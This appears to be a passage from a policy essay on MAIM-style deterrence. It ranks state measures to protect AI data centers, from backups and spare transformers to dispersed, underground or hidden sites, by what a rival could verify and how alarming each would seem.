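| Measure | What a rival can still check | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Backup copies and spare transformers | As much as before | Ordinary precaution |
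| Declared surface sites linked by fibre | Location, size and power use | Normal expansion, or a training run that is harder to stop |
| Small declared underground sites | Location and power use, and the chips if inspectors can enter | Reserve for a crisis |
| Large underground training campus | Location and power use | Bid to race beyond the reach of attack |
| Hidden sites and decoys | Very little | Preparation for a secret race |

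Backups and spares rank highest because they speed up recovery without putting the chips out of reach. Their drawback is that they could lead a determined rival to choose a more damaging attack. Hitting a substation is one of the milder ways to stop a data center, but if the state can replace its transformers within weeks, the rival may target the chips instead, which are harder to replace.

Dispersal over declared sites is harder to judge. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, lists dispersal, hardening and concealment as ways a state could subvert the system. The commenter suggests that states could threaten to attack anyone who tried to build a large underground data center. But companies also disperse their data centers to find enough electricity, so a rival would struggle to tell a precaution against attack from ordinary growth. Dispersal is probably least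 alarming if it happens as new sites open, rather than suddenly during a crisis.

The ranking assumes that the rival mainly fears the next large training run and believes at least some of what it can observe. If it fears the models that a state already has, small underground sites that keep them running could alarm it more than a large campus that trains new ones. If it assumes the worst whatever it sees, openness only helps the rival find targets.
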